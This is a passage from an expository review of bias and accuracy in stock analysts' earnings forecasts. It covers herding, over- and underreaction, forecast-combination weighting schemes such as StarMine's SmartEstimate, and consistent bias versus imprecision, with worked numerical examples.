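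General optimism would also produce the pattern in the last column. If analysts added a few cents to every forecast, forecasts above the consensus would overshoot more often and those below it less often. The regression is better evidence because a constant bias changes its intercept but not the slope, b. The intercept was about 13 cents in both groups, while the slopes differed greatly.

Random noise is harder to rule out because it can raise b without any exaggeration, just as it can create apparent overreaction to news. If noise made up 19 percent of the variance in analysts' distance from the consensus, b would be 0.19 even if analysts weighted their information correctly. Differences in optimism between analysts would have a similar effect. Neither noise alone nor a constant bias explains why the slope is negative below the consensus, so the asymmetry is stronger evidence of misweighting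 than the overall value of b.

The misweighting largely disappears before the announcement. Among forecasts above the consensus, the share that turned out too high fell from about 80 percent two years ahead to 50 percent one month ahead. Among forecasts below the consensus, that share rose from about 25 percent to 50 percent over the same period. A correction based on long-horizon forecasts would therefore make the final forecasts less accurate.

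### Reputation, careers and the case for herding

Chen and Jiang attribute exaggeration mainly to incentives. Analysts with good private information typically deviate far from the consensus, so a weaker analyst can do the same to look skilled. Bold forecasts may also generate trading commissions. In their data, analysts exaggerated good news more when the company's shares were heavily traded and when the analyst's employer later underwrote the company's securities.

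They also found that more able analysts exaggerated less than others with similar track records, which they take as evidence against overconfidence. They measured ability by how often an analyst's forecasts would move the consensus toward reported earnings. But a forecast on the wrong side of the consensus lowers this measure and also counts as overshooting, so part of the relationship follows from how the measures are defined. The finding is more credible because it also held when they measured ability by whether *Institutional Investor* had ranked the analyst among the best.

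Career concerns can also push analysts toward the consensus, because being wrong alone may hurt an analyst more than being wrong with everyone else. Chen and Jiang found that analysts held back more on bad news as they gained experience, and they suggest that errors do the most damage to an analyst's reputation early in a career.

Banerjee, Gondhi and Zhao (2026), in *Analyst Forecast Biases and the Cost of Wishful Thinking*, found evidence more consistent with herding. In I/B/E/S forecasts for 2007 to 2025, they showed that analysts revised annual EPS forecasts too little in response to news, and that this was somewhat more pronounced among those newest to a company. In their model, this comes from an incentive to stay near the consensus. But ordinary caution could also make analysts revise too little, and the difference between newer and longer-serving analysts was significant only at the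 10 percent level.

The two sets of findings are compatible if analysts respond differently to public and private news. Taipliadis (2024), in *Heterogeneous Responses to Signals and the Predictability of Forecast Errors*, tested this with analysts' revenue forecasts for US companies. Taipliadis used a statistical filter to estimate how a rational consensus would change each day, and treated an analyst's departures from that consensus as responses to private news. When news justified a 1 percent revision, analysts revised by 0.03 percentage points too little if the news was public and 0.08 too much if it was private. This pattern also predicted forecast errors out of sample. Noise in an individual forecast would again look like overreaction to private news, but correcting for the apparent overreaction would still improve that analyst's forecast.

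### Why individuals can overreact while the consensus underreacts

Analysts underreact if earnings tend to exceed their new forecasts after an upward revision, and overreact if earnings tend to fall short. Individual analysts can overreact even when the average of their forecasts underreacts. In the earlier example, ten analysts share a public signal of $1.00 and have private signals that average $1.08. If they exaggerate by giving private information a weight of 0.6, the consensus rises to $1.048. An analyst with a private signal of $1.08 should have forecast $1.04 and has overreacted by 0.8 cents. But all the signals together justify $1.073, so the consensus has underreacted by 2.5 cents. It would overreact only if analysts gave private information a weight above 0.91.

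In *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2017) found this combination in forecasts of macroeconomic and financial variables. Earnings forecasts do not show the same split. Banerjee and colleagues regressed the reported figure minus the forecast on the latest revision, so a positive coefficient means underreaction. For EPS one year ahead, the coefficient was 0.107 for the consensus and 0.058 for individual analysts, so both underreacted. At horizons of three years or more, the coefficients were −0.294 and −0.110, so both overreacted.

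The consensus coefficient is also an estimate of the multiple that Kim and colleagues recommend. Using it would mean adding about 1 cent when the consensus has risen by 10 cents, compared with 8 cents in the example of ten analysts. The sample averaged about two qualifying forecasts per company and year, but with two analysts the example still implies adding about 3 cents. One likely reason for the difference is that these revisions span a year and consist largely of public news, such as the latest annual results. Extrapolating public news gives shared information even more weight.

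Revisions explained 1.9 percent of the variation in errors in one-year consensus forecasts, so adjusting for them would cut squared error by only about 2 percent, even within the sample. For forecasts three or more years ahead, the adjustment would have to go in the opposite direction.

### What happens when forecasters cannot see the consensus

Experiments on Estimize, a website where professionals, students and other users forecast earnings, provide more direct evidence that copying makes the average forecast less accurate. In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2015) first studied 1,317 quarterly announcements from 2012 to 2014. Users who had viewed other people's forecasts were individually more accurate, but the consensus was less accurate when more users had viewed them.

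An average of forecasts can give too much weight to early information even if no analyst herds, in the sense of departing from their own best estimate. Suppose three analysts have equally good private signals, and each combines their own with those revealed by earlier forecasts. The first publishes their signal, the second the average of two signals, and the third the average of all three. In the average of these forecasts, the first signal has a weight of 61 percent and the third only 11 percent. If each signal has an expected squared error of 9, the average forecast has an expected squared error of 4.2, compared with 3 for the last forecast alone.

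Users choose whether to look at other forecasts, so Da and Huang also ran an experiment with Estimize in 2015. They hid existing forecasts from randomly selected users, then revealed them and let the users revise. In a pilot with 13 stocks, the average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten stocks, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would occur about 4 percent of the time. Estimize began hiding the consensus from all forecasters in November 2015.

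Brokerage analysts publish their forecasts, so investors cannot hide them from other analysts in the same way. Estimize's users also had different incentives from analysts, including a points system that encouraged bold forecasts. The experiment shows that seeing other forecasts can make a consensus worse, but it does not measure how much this affects the Wall Street consensus.

### Diversity of forecasts

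The public and private signal model implies that averaging ten analysts' forecasts improves accuracy less if the analysts share sources. If five analysts shared one private signal and the other five shared another, the squared error of the average forecast in the main example would rise from 0.275 to 0.375.

Drake, Moon and Warren (2024), in *Classifying Forecasts*, looked for such differences in 370,771 quarterly forecasts from 2010 to 2017. They chose 12 public variables, including sales growth, recent share returns and changes in the consensus, and fitted several regressions that each weighted these variables differently. A computer repeatedly matched revisions to the regressions that fitted them best and re-estimated the weights until the groups settled. This produced five main types:

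- "quant" forecasts, which relied on financial and performance data
- "herder" forecasts, which closely followed changes in the consensus
- "contrarian" forecasts, which moved against other analysts' signals
- "independent" forecasts, which the public variables explained least well
- "sundry" forecasts, which had no clear pattern

Independent forecasts were the most accurate, with errors about half as large as those of quant forecasts. A consensus with more types of analyst was more dispersed but more accurate. For a company with seven analysts of three types, the accuracy gain associated with adding an eighth analyst was 2.2 times as large if that analyst was of a new type rather than an existing one. The paper's introduction gives the advantage as 44 percent, but its detailed calculation supports the 2.2 figure.

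That comparison holds dispersion constant, even though new types tend to increase it and greater dispersion is associated with lower accuracy. When dispersion is allowed to change, a rough calculation from the published coefficients puts the gain from a new type at only about 1.2 times the gain from an existing one. The study also cannot show that diversity caused the improvement, because companies may attract a wider range of forecasts when more information about them is available.

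The types describe individual forecasts, and analysts switch between them. Among analysts covering three companies in a quarter, only 6.7 percent used the same type for all three. An analyst's past forecasts are a poor guide to the type of the next one, so an investor who wants a diverse consensus would have to classify each new forecast.

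## Weighting analysts by expected accuracy

An average that gives more weight to more accurate analysts should come closer to reported earnings than the consensus does. The best weights are easy to calculate if we know how large each analyst's errors tend to be and how correlated the errors are across analysts. In practice we have to estimate both from short records, and mistakes in the weights can reduce accuracy by more than weighting for skill improves it.

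### The best weights when error sizes are known

Bates and Granger derived the best weights in 1969, for a problem that Elliott and Liao, economists at the University of California, San Diego, still pose in the same form: how to combine several forecasts of one outcome into a single number. Assume that each forecast is unbiased and that the weights add up to one. The pooled error is then the weighted average of the individual errors. If these errors are uncorrelated and analyst i's errors have a standard deviation of σᵢ, then:

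variance of pooled error = w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + … + w_N²σ_N²

Moving a little weight from analyst 2 to analyst 1 changes this variance in proportion to w₁σ₁² − w₂σ₂². Unless that difference is zero, a move in one direction or the other would reduce the variance. At the best weights, wσ² must therefore be the same for every analyst, which gives:

wᵢ = (1/σᵢ²) ÷ (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + … + 1/σ_N²)

An analyst whose errors are twice as large gets a quarter of the weight. The table applies the formula to three analysts.

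| Standard deviation of errors | 1/σ² | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4¢ | 0.0625 | 0.53 |
| 5¢ | 0.0400 | 0.34 |
| 8¢ | 0.0156 | 0.13 |

The variance of the pooled error is 8.5, which is one divided by the sum of the middle column, so the standard deviation is 2.9 cents. Equal weights give a variance of (16 + 25 + 64)/9, or 11.7, and a standard deviation of 3.4 cents. The best weights therefore reduce the standard deviation by 15 percent. Including even the least accurate analyst helps, because the best combination of the other two has a standard deviation of 3.1 cents.

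The gain nearly disappears when the analysts also share a common error. If an unforeseeable event adds the same error to all three forecasts, with a standard deviation of 10 cents, the pooled error is 10.57 cents with equal weights and 10.41 cents with the best weights, an improvement of 1.4 percent. The best weights do not change, but any average whose weights add up to one contains the full common error.

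The common error may be even larger in practice than in this example. Here the consensus error is less than twice the dispersion of the forecasts, whereas Guedj and Bouchaud found ratios of 3 or more. At a ratio of 3, the best weights would reduce the error by only about 0.5 percent.

Weighting can help more when some analysts have information that others lack. If two of five analysts have not yet allowed for a plant closure that will cost 10 cents a share, their forecasts make the average 4 cents too high. Giving all the weight to the other three removes this error. A scheme that favors up-to-date forecasts can therefore reduce error much more than one that only favors analysts with smaller independent errors.

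### Correlated errors and negative weights

When errors are correlated to different degrees, the weights also depend on the correlations. For two analysts whose errors have a covariance of c (their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations), the variance of the pooled error is smallest when:

w₁ = (σ₂² − c) ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2c)

Take two analysts with standard deviations of 4 and 8 cents.

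| Correlation of errors | Weight on the 4¢ analyst | Weight on the 8¢ analyst |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | −0.25 |

The negative weight helps because the weaker analyst tends to make the same mistakes as the better one, only larger. If the weaker analyst's forecast is 4 cents above the better one's, both are probably too high, and the formula subtracts 1 cent from the better forecast. This reduces the standard deviation of the error from 4 cents to 3.7. For more than two analysts, let Σ be the table of variances and covariances and **1** a column of ones. The best weights are Σ⁻¹**1** ÷ (**1**′Σ⁻¹**1**).

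### Why estimated weights often lose to equal ones

Forecasters in many fields have found that a simple average often beats weights estimated from past errors, a result economists call the forecast combination puzzle. *Bias–Variance Trade-Off and Shrinkage of Weights in Forecast Combination* explains it as a trade-off. Estimating weights makes use of past data but introduces estimation error, because past errors partly reflect luck. Equal weights avoid this error by ignoring the data. Moving the estimated weights partway toward equal weights is a compromise.

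For 20 analysts, the full formula requires estimates of 20 variances and 190 correlations, but five years of quarterly results provide only 20 outcomes. With so little data, some analysts will appear to have offsetting errors by chance, and the formula will give them large positive or negative weights.

Luck distorts the weights even if we ignore the correlations. Suppose a large group of equally skilled analysts make independent, normally distributed errors, and we weight each analyst by the inverse of their mean squared error over the last n quarters. The lucky ones get too much weight, which raises the squared error of the pooled forecast by a fraction of 2/(n − 4) compared with equal weights, or 25 percent with 12 quarters of data.

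Differences in skill have to be large to make up for this. In the earlier comparisons of past records, the better analysts' errors were 4 to 8 percent smaller in the following year. If half of the analysts have errors 4 percent below average and half 4 percent above, perfect weights would reduce the squared error by 0.6 percent. Estimated weights would need about 315 quarters of data, or nearly 80 years, to do as well as equal weights. True differences may be larger than past records show. If the gap between the two halves were 30 percent instead of 8, about 25 quarters would be enough.

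Many analysts do not have records that long, and their skill can change over the years it takes to measure it.

Capistrán and Timmermann (2008), in *Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts*, used a simulation to measure how much accuracy is lost by estimating weights. In one experiment all forecasters were equally good, so the correct weights were equal. Capistrán and Timmermann estimated weights by regressing past outcomes on past forecasts, requiring the weights to add up to one. The table shows the resulting mean squared error as a multiple of the error with equal weights.

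| Forecasters | 50 past periods | 100 past periods | 200 past periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.06 | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| 20 | 1.67 | 1.22 | 1.11 |

Fifty quarterly announcements would span more than 12 years. With 20 forecasters and 50 periods, the ratio rose to 1.72 when the weights did not have to add up to one, and to 1.79 when the regression also included a constant. Following only the forecaster with the best past record was much worse, with a ratio of 3.79.

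Weighting forecasters by the inverse of their past squared error did much better, with a ratio of 0.95. That small gain is doubtful, because when all forecasters are equally good, no weights that add up to one and rely only on past data should beat equal weights. It is safer to conclude that this method does little harm, since its weights stay close to equal.

### Analysts who enter and leave

Estimating the weights by regression also requires periods in which all the forecasters issued forecasts. If one analyst covered a company from 2018 to 2021 and another from 2022 to 2025, they have no quarters in common from which to estimate how their errors are related.

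To study this problem, Capistrán and Timmermann simulated forecasters who came and went as they do in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of US economic forecasters. They treated 40 percent of the forecasters as frequent participants, who had an 84 percent chance of responding if they had responded in the previous quarter but only a 41 percent chance if they had not.

The regression methods used only forecasters with at least 20 consecutive forecasts. In about a third of the periods, too few forecasters qualified, so the researchers used equal weights instead. In the other periods, they discarded the forecasts of everyone who did not qualify. Both steps reduced what the regressions could gain over the simple average, which uses every forecast.

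Simple comparisons of past errors can also be distorted when analysts start or stop covering a company. Suppose two equally good analysts have errors of 4 cents in ordinary quarters. One has covered the company for 12 quarters, including a crisis quarter with an error of 40 cents, and the other started just after the crisis. Their mean squared errors are 148 and 16, so weighting by the inverse of these gives the newcomer 90 percent of the weight. Measuring each error relative to other analysts' errors in the same quarter largely avoids this distortion.

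Capistrán and Timmermann then tested the methods on actual survey forecasts of 14 economic variables, such as inflation and unemployment, one to four quarters ahead. They estimated the first weights from 30 past forecasts and updated them each quarter, which left 74 to 77 out-of-sample forecasts for each variable, depending on the horizon. Regression weights were less accurate than equal weights in every case. Only two approaches had lower errors than the simple average. One weighted forecasters by inverse squared error, with equal weights for those without a long record, and the other corrected the average for bias.

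They also checked whether poor forecasters were more likely to leave the survey, which would make a long record a sign of quality, but found very little evidence of this. The link between poor forecasting and leaving is somewhat stronger among the stock analysts that Chan and colleagues studied, but still too weak to make long service a good basis for weights.

Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2012) reached the same conclusion using the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters (cited in Nilsson and Svensson, 2019, *Accuracy of Analysts’ Earnings Estimates*). They tried several kinds of weights, including weights based on past performance. No method was best throughout, and they saw no case for replacing the equal-weighted average.

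### Using recent forecasts only

Weighting schemes for stock analysts mostly avoid estimating correlations. They differ in how much they have to learn about each analyst.

| Scheme | What we have to estimate | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Recent forecasts only | A maximum age | All analysts' forecasts, or a fixed rule |
| Inverse past squared error | One error size per analyst | The analyst's own record |
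| Weights predicted from attributes | One coefficient per attribute | Thousands of forecasts by all analysts |
| Contribution weights | One score per analyst | The analyst's own record and those of peers |

The simplest scheme gives equal weight to recent forecasts and none to old ones. Brown (1991), cited in Koenraadt's *Predicting stock market responses by debiasing the financial analyst consensus* (2018), found that averaging only forecasts from the 30 days before the announcement improved accuracy. The rule uses no information about individual analysts, so a newcomer's recent forecast counts as much as a veteran's.

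Discarding old forecasts leaves fewer to average, so less of the independent error cancels. Suppose n fresh forecasts have independent errors with variance v. Adding an older forecast to their equal-weighted average helps only if its error variance is below (2 + 1/n) × v. With four fresh forecasts, the limit is 2.25 times the variance of a fresh forecast's error, or 1.5 times its standard deviation. If the fresh forecasts' errors have a standard deviation of 4 cents, an older forecast improves the average if its error has a standard deviation below 6 cents.

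If every ten days of age adds 1 cent of error, as in the earlier example, we would drop forecasts once they are about 20 days older than the fresh ones. The cut-off should be stricter when several old forecasts predate the same piece of news, because their errors are in the same direction and do not cancel. It should be looser when there are only one or two fresh forecasts and no important news has arrived.

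An average of recent forecasts is also the right benchmark for more elaborate schemes. Most of them take forecast age into account, so they could beat the ordinary consensus just by giving recent forecasts more weight, even if knowing who made each forecast adds nothing.

### Weights from past errors

Weighting analysts by the inverse of their past squared error is the most direct use of the formula for uncorrelated errors. But an analyst's past errors include the common error, which pushes the weights toward equality. In the example with a common error of 10 cents, the three analysts' total errors have standard deviations of 10.8, 11.2 and 12.8 cents. Inverse weighting gives them weights of 0.38, 0.35 and 0.27 instead of the best weights of 0.53, 0.34 and 0.13, and achieves only about half of the possible 1.4 percent gain. Using each analyst's distance from the average error of their peers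 would bring the weights closer to the best ones, but luck also affects these weights the most.

Evidence on weighting stock analysts by their track records is mixed. Zhong (2019), in *Essays on Predicting and Explaining the Cross Section of Stock Returns*, built an accuracy-weighted average of all analysts' forecasts, called the Smart Consensus, and found that it predicted EPS more accurately than the simple average. Nilsson and Svensson weighted brokerage firms by how well their forecasts had predicted the EPS of US companies between 2009 and 2018. None of their weighted averages differed significantly from the equal-weighted one.

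The two studies may disagree partly because they weighted different things. A brokerage firm's record combines the work of many analysts, and the lasting differences Chan and colleagues found between brokerages were too small to exploit or detect easily.

Longer records may help in weighting analysts when they forecast the same thing repeatedly. Brown, Gay and Turac (2008), in *Creating a “Smart” Conditional Consensus Forecast*, studied analysts' forecasts of 26 macroeconomic statistics between 1998 and 2007 and found that long-term past accuracy helped determine whether accuracy persisted. Five years of forecasting a monthly statistic gives 60 errors to learn from, compared with 20 for a company's quarterly earnings.

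### Weights predicted from attributes

When analysts have short records, we can predict their accuracy from attributes such as forecast age and experience rather than estimating it separately for each analyst. We use all analysts' forecasts to estimate how accuracy varies with these attributes, then apply the result to any analyst, including those who have just started covering a company.

Butler, Markov and Kraft (2007), in *On the Weighting of Individual Analyst Forecasts in the Consensus*, based the weights on the forecast's age, the broker's size and the analyst's experience. For forecasts issued in the last 60 days before an announcement, these weights reduced mean squared error by 3 percent with four forecasts and by 15 percent with 20. Root mean squared error, which measures the typical size of an error, fell by about 1.5 and 8 percent.

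The gain from weighting increases with the number of forecasts, which suggests that the weights do more than favor analysts with smaller independent errors. If that were all they did, the gain should shrink as analysts are added, because averaging already removes most of the independent error and leaves the common error. In the example with a common error of 10 cents, the best weights reduce squared error by 2.9 percent with three analysts but by only 0.5 percent with 18 (six of each type).

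Butler and colleagues found the opposite, so their weights probably worked in some other way. One likely explanation is that among 20 forecasts from a 60-day window, some are almost always very recent and include news the others lack. Companies with 20 analysts also differ from those with four, which may account for some of the increase. The comparison is with an equally weighted average of forecasts up to 60 days old, so averaging only the newest forecasts might have achieved much of the same gain. If the weights were fitted to the same announcements used to test them, the 15 percent would overstate what an investor could have achieved at the time.

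Brown and Mohammad (2001) reported a larger improvement, a 16 percent reduction in forecast errors. According to *Are All Experts Equally Good?* (Ban and Mansour, 2018), Brown and Mohammad predicted each analyst's accuracy from how recent the forecast was, how often the analyst revised, the brokerage's reputation, the analyst's experience, and the number of companies and industries the analyst covered. They then ranked the analysts covering each company by predicted accuracy and based the weights on the ranks.

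A ranking discards the size of the differences between analysts. The best of five analysts gets the same weight whether their predicted error is 1 percent or 30 percent below the next analyst's. *Aggregating Earnings per Share Forecasts* (Slavin, 2007), an undergraduate research paper at the University of Pennsylvania, used the predicted size of the error instead and added the analyst's error in the previous period as a predictor. It reported a 29 percent reduction in error.

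Slavin worked with annual earnings and excluded forecasts made less than 30 days before the end of the fiscal period, which is about two months before the announcement. The method, as Ban and Mansour set it out for their own version, has three steps:

1. Regress analysts' relative errors in one period on their attributes, each measured relative to the average for analysts of the same company.
2. Use the coefficients to predict each analyst's relative error in the next period.
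3. Give zero weight to analysts whose predicted error is above average, and weight each of the others by the amount their predicted error is below average, raised to a power r.

Slavin set r to 2, and Ban and Mansour set it to 1.2. Because the coefficients come from the previous period, the test is out of sample. Each regression has plenty of data. Every quarter, Ban and Mansour fitted six coefficients to forecasts for hundreds of announcements, each covered by at least eight analysts.

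The third step produces very uneven weights. The table compares that step with the formula for uncorrelated errors, using five analysts whose predicted relative errors range from 30 percent below average to 30 percent above. The last row assumes the predictions are exactly right and the analysts' errors are independent.

| Predicted relative error | Equal weights | Best weights | r = 1.2 | r = 2 |
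|---|---|---|---|---|
| −30% | 20% | 36% | 79% | 90% |
| −10% | 20% | 22% | 21% | 10% |
| 0% | 20% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| +10% | 20% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| +30% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Pooled squared error (equal weights = 1) | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.64 | 1.95 |

If the forecasts' errors were independent, Slavin's weights would almost double the squared error, because they lose nearly all the benefit of averaging. A 29 percent improvement is therefore plausible only if the forecasts given zero weight shared errors that the others did not. Old forecasts that predate the same news would share such errors, and forecast age is one of the predictors. This again suggests testing the method against an average of recent forecasts.

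According to Ban and Mansour, both studies report the median improvement, which is the middle value of the percentage changes in consensus error across announcements. A method can do well on this measure and still make forecasts worse on average. If the consensus is off by 10 cents on each of three announcements and the new forecast is off by 7, 7 and 20 cents, the median improvement is 30 percent, but the average error rises from 10 to 11.3 cents. The 16 and 29 percent figures are therefore not comparable with the 15 percent that Butler and colleagues report for mean squared error.

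Ban and Mansour found that accuracy weights of this kind improved forecast accuracy by only a few percent, using quarterly forecasts for large companies from 2010 to 2016. Forecast age and past error were the predictors that mattered. Leaving out brokerage size, how often the analyst revised or the number of companies covered hardly changed the results.

### Contribution weights

An analyst whose errors offset those of others can improve an average without being especially accurate. Budescu and Chen (2014) proposed weights that reward this. For each past outcome, they compare the accuracy of the group's average with and without a given forecaster. The average difference is the forecaster's contribution. Forecasters with negative contributions get no weight, and the others get weights in proportion to their contributions.

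The earlier example of five analysts shows how this differs from rewarding accuracy. The company earned $1.04, and the consensus forecast was 1 cent too high.

| Analyst | Own error | Consensus error without the analyst | Contribution | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5¢ | 2.50¢ | +1.50¢ | 33% |
| B | 3¢ | 2.00¢ | +1.00¢ | 22% |
| C | 2¢ | 1.75¢ | +0.75¢ | 17% |
| D | 1¢ | 1.00¢ | 0 | 0% |
| E | 14¢ | 2.25¢ | +1.25¢ | 28% |

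D was the most accurate but gets no weight, because D's forecast equaled the consensus and removing it changed nothing. E had the largest error but gets 28 percent, because E's forecast offset three that were too low. That weight would make sense if E reliably erred in the opposite direction from the others, but E's forecast was simply old. It takes many quarters of scores to distinguish useful differences from chance. The scores must also be re-estimated when the group changes, because each analyst's contribution depends on who else is in it.

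Koenraadt's master's thesis applied the method to I/B/E/S forecasts from 2011 to 2017. The contribution-weighted forecast was more accurate than the consensus but no more accurate than simpler versions of the same model, so the detailed weights added little accuracy.

Koenraadt also tested whether the gap between the weighted forecast and the consensus predicted the earnings surprise, and found no relationship in the full sample. This casts doubt on the gain in accuracy. Let C be the consensus, S the weighted forecast and A the reported figure. The difference between their mean squared errors is:

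error of C − error of S = 2 × average of (A − C)(S − C) − average of (S − C)²

The weighted forecast is better only if the right-hand side is positive. This requires a slope above one-half in a regression of the surprise, A − C, on the gap, S − C, with no intercept. For example, if the weighted forecast is 4 cents above the consensus, the company has to beat the consensus by more than 2 cents on average. If the gap does not predict surprises at all, the weighted forecast will be less accurate than the consensus in squared error. Koenraadt's two results can both be right if the gain was very small, or if it appeared in typical errors but not in the large ones that dominate squared error.

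### StarMine's SmartEstimate

The best-known commercial scheme is SmartEstimate, a product of StarMine, which now belongs to LSEG. *20 years of StarMine SmartEstimates, 20 years of outperformance* (Dhillon, 2021) traces the scheme to 1995, when StarMine's founder, Joe Gatto, looked up forecasts for Dell and found that they ranged from $1.98 to $4.14 a share, with an average of about $3.00. Gatto decided to measure analysts' past accuracy and give the better ones more weight.

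LSEG's *StarMine SmartEstimates* describes a product that weights forecasts by the analyst's accuracy and by how recent the forecast is, and excludes stale, clustered and outlying forecasts. It covers 23,000 companies, with a history that starts in 1998. According to an LSEG white paper, the weights rely on LSEG's finding that analysts' accuracy persists "when measured properly". The exact formula is proprietary.

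Dhillon reports much stronger persistence than academic researchers have found. According to Dhillon, the most accurate analysts are about four times as likely to stay in the top category as to fall to the lowest. In Chan and colleagues' data, the ratio for the most accurate quarter of analysts was only 1.3. StarMine rates analysts from one to five stars, so its top and bottom groups may be more extreme. Its accuracy measure may also reward analysts for revising early, which is more a habit than a matter of luck and so would persist more.

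StarMine calls the percentage gap between SmartEstimate and the I/B/E/S average the Predicted Surprise. Dhillon reports that when the gap is larger than 2 percent in either direction, it correctly predicts whether the company will beat or miss the consensus about 70 percent of the time for EPS and 78 percent for revenue. StarMine published tests in 2001, 2009 and 2018. In the 2018 test, performance was essentially the same from 1998 to November 2008 as in the following nine years. This is some evidence that the formula does not merely fit past data, although StarMine ran the test itself.

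A 70 percent success rate is hard to interpret because most companies beat the consensus anyway. For example, 75 percent of the companies with a large gap might beat it.

| Signals that predict a beat | Beat rate after a positive signal | Beat rate after a negative signal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 55% |
| 80% | 78% | 63% |

Both rows have an overall success rate of 70 percent, but the signal is far more informative in the first. Predicting a beat every time would be right more often than the signal in both cases, for 75 percent of companies. The share of beats can be even higher. *S&P 500 Earnings Insight* (Dhillon, 2026) reports that 85 percent of the companies that had announced results by early August had beaten EPS forecasts. A fair assessment therefore has to give separate success rates for predicted beats and predicted misses.

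StarMine's published picks avoid this problem. Before each earnings season, its researchers named five companies they expected to beat the consensus and five they expected to miss. If 75 percent of companies beat, random picks would be right for 75 percent of the first group and 25 percent of the second, or half overall. Over 36 quarters, the US picks were right 75 percent of the time. This is strong evidence that the underlying signal is informative, though the researchers chose a few promising cases each quarter and applied extra rules and some of their own judgement.

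The published results do not show how much of the information in SmartEstimate comes from analysts' past accuracy and how much from the recency of their forecasts. Dhillon notes that the gap between SmartEstimate and the consensus can last for weeks, and that the consensus often moves toward SmartEstimate as more analysts update their forecasts. An equal-weighted average of recent forecasts would also lead the consensus in this way. Zhong's Smart Consensus is the closest independent test of the general idea, but it uses a different formula.

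A comparison by FactSet, a competitor, does isolate the effect of the analyst's record, for revenue. FactSet's composite forecast gives the most weight to recent forecasts from the best analysts. The composite for revenue was more accurate than the consensus 51.8 percent of the time when FactSet judged analysts by their past EPS forecasts, and 56.6 percent of the time when it judged them by their past revenue forecasts. Skill at forecasting revenue therefore seems to be partly separate from skill at forecasting EPS, and a weighting scheme should use analysts' records for the figure it is trying to predict.

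## Consistent bias as distinct from imprecision

Consistent bias and imprecision can both make an analyst's past errors large, but only the bias is easy to correct. Suppose one analyst's forecasts are always 3 cents too low, while another's are 2 cents too high half the time and 2 cents too low the other half. The second analyst's errors are smaller, but anyone who knows the first analyst's bias can add 3 cents and get the exact figure. The direction of the second analyst's next error is unpredictable, so it can't be corrected in the same way. Hilary and Hsu (2013), in *Analyst Forecast Consistency*, use this example to argue that investors should value consistent errors more than small ones.

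An analyst's mean squared error has two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance of the errors

This is 9 + 0 for the first analyst and 0 + 4 for the second. Subtracting the bias from future forecasts removes the first term of each sum and leaves the second term.

Bias also distorts weights based on past errors, so we need to correct for it before calculating them. Suppose, more realistically, that the first analyst's errors average −3 cents with a standard deviation of 1 cent, and the second analyst's errors average zero with a standard deviation of 2 cents. Their mean squared errors are 10 and 4, so weighting each analyst by the inverse of these values gives the first 29 percent of the weight. After we correct the bias, the mean squared errors are 1 and 4, and the first analyst should get 80 percent.

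### How share prices respond to consistent analysts

Hilary and Hsu tested whether investors adjust for consistent bias, using quarterly forecasts from 1994 to 2006. For each of 38,096 analyst-company pairs, they estimated how strongly the share price responded over three days to the analyst's forecast revisions. They ranked the analysts covering each company on consistency (the standard deviation of their errors) and accuracy (the average size of their errors). Both rankings ran from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

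The average price response was 14.36. The response was 8.71 points higher for the most consistent analyst than for the least consistent, but the difference between the most and least accurate analysts was only 1.97 points. A few extreme responses may have widened the gap between these two effects. When Hilary and Hsu took square roots to reduce the influence of those responses, the effect of consistency fell from more than four times that of accuracy to 1.6 times.

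These rankings used each analyst's whole record, including quarters that investors had not yet seen. When they used only the previous eight quarters, consistency still had a significant effect and accuracy did not, but the evidence for consistency was much weaker.

Hilary and Hsu found that an analyst's consistency in a later six quarters did not predict how strongly prices responded to the analyst's forecasts in the first six. This suggests that investors learn from the track record. If consistent analysts moved prices because they had better access to managers instead, prices should respond strongly to their forecasts from the start. However, measures based on six quarters are so noisy that a real relationship would be easy to miss.

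Consistency mattered about two and a half times as much for companies with high institutional ownership as for those with low, as we would expect if professional investors are better at correcting bias. Consistent analysts were also less likely to move to a smaller brokerage, while accuracy made no significant difference.

However, investors do not fully correct for the bias. Veenman and Verwijmeren (2018) found in *Do Investors Fully Unravel Persistent Pessimism in Analysts' Earnings Forecasts?* that past pessimism predicted both the direction of the next earnings surprise and the share's return around the announcement. If prices had fully allowed for the pessimism, it would not have predicted the return.

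### Deliberate lowballing

Some analysts may lowball, publishing a forecast below their own best estimate so that the company can beat it. Hilary and Hsu propose that managers reward these analysts with better information. Suppose that without this information an analyst makes unbiased forecasts whose errors have a standard deviation of 4 cents. With it, the standard deviation falls to 1 cent, but the analyst publishes a figure 4 cents below the unbiased estimate. The mean squared error rises from 16 to 17, so the analyst looks slightly less accurate. The mean squared error falls to 1 for an investor who adds back the 4 cents.

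In 286,104 observations, analysts who forecast too low more often than their peers were more consistent and less accurate. The analyst who did so most often scored 0.20 higher on consistency and 0.11 lower on accuracy than the one who did so least often.

But the way Hilary and Hsu measured lowballing could produce part of its link with consistency, because they counted how often forecasts were too low, not by how much. Suppose two analysts are each 2 cents too low on average, with normally distributed errors. An analyst whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 cent will be too low 98 percent of the time, while one with a standard deviation of 4 cents will be too low only 69 percent of the time. The more consistent analyst would count as the bigger lowballer, even though their average biases are the same and neither is deliberate.

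Since October 2000, the US Regulation Fair Disclosure has required companies to give material information to all investors at the same time, which should make private access less valuable. Hilary and Hsu found that analysts lowballed less after the change and that their errors were less consistent, even allowing for a trend over time. This also supports their explanation, but other rules changed during those years too, for example through the 2003 settlement between large brokerages and regulators over biased research.

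### How persistent the bias is

A correction based on past errors works only if the bias continues. Jensen, Plumlee and Yohn (2022), in *Understanding Analyst Behavior*, compared analysts' first and last forecasts of annual earnings in 182,712 cases from 2002 to 2017. Both forecasts were too low in 39.6 percent of cases, while the first was too high and the last too low in 23.6 percent. Most of the final forecasts that were too low had therefore been too low from the start. That could reflect habitual caution, but an unexpectedly good year would also leave both forecasts too low.

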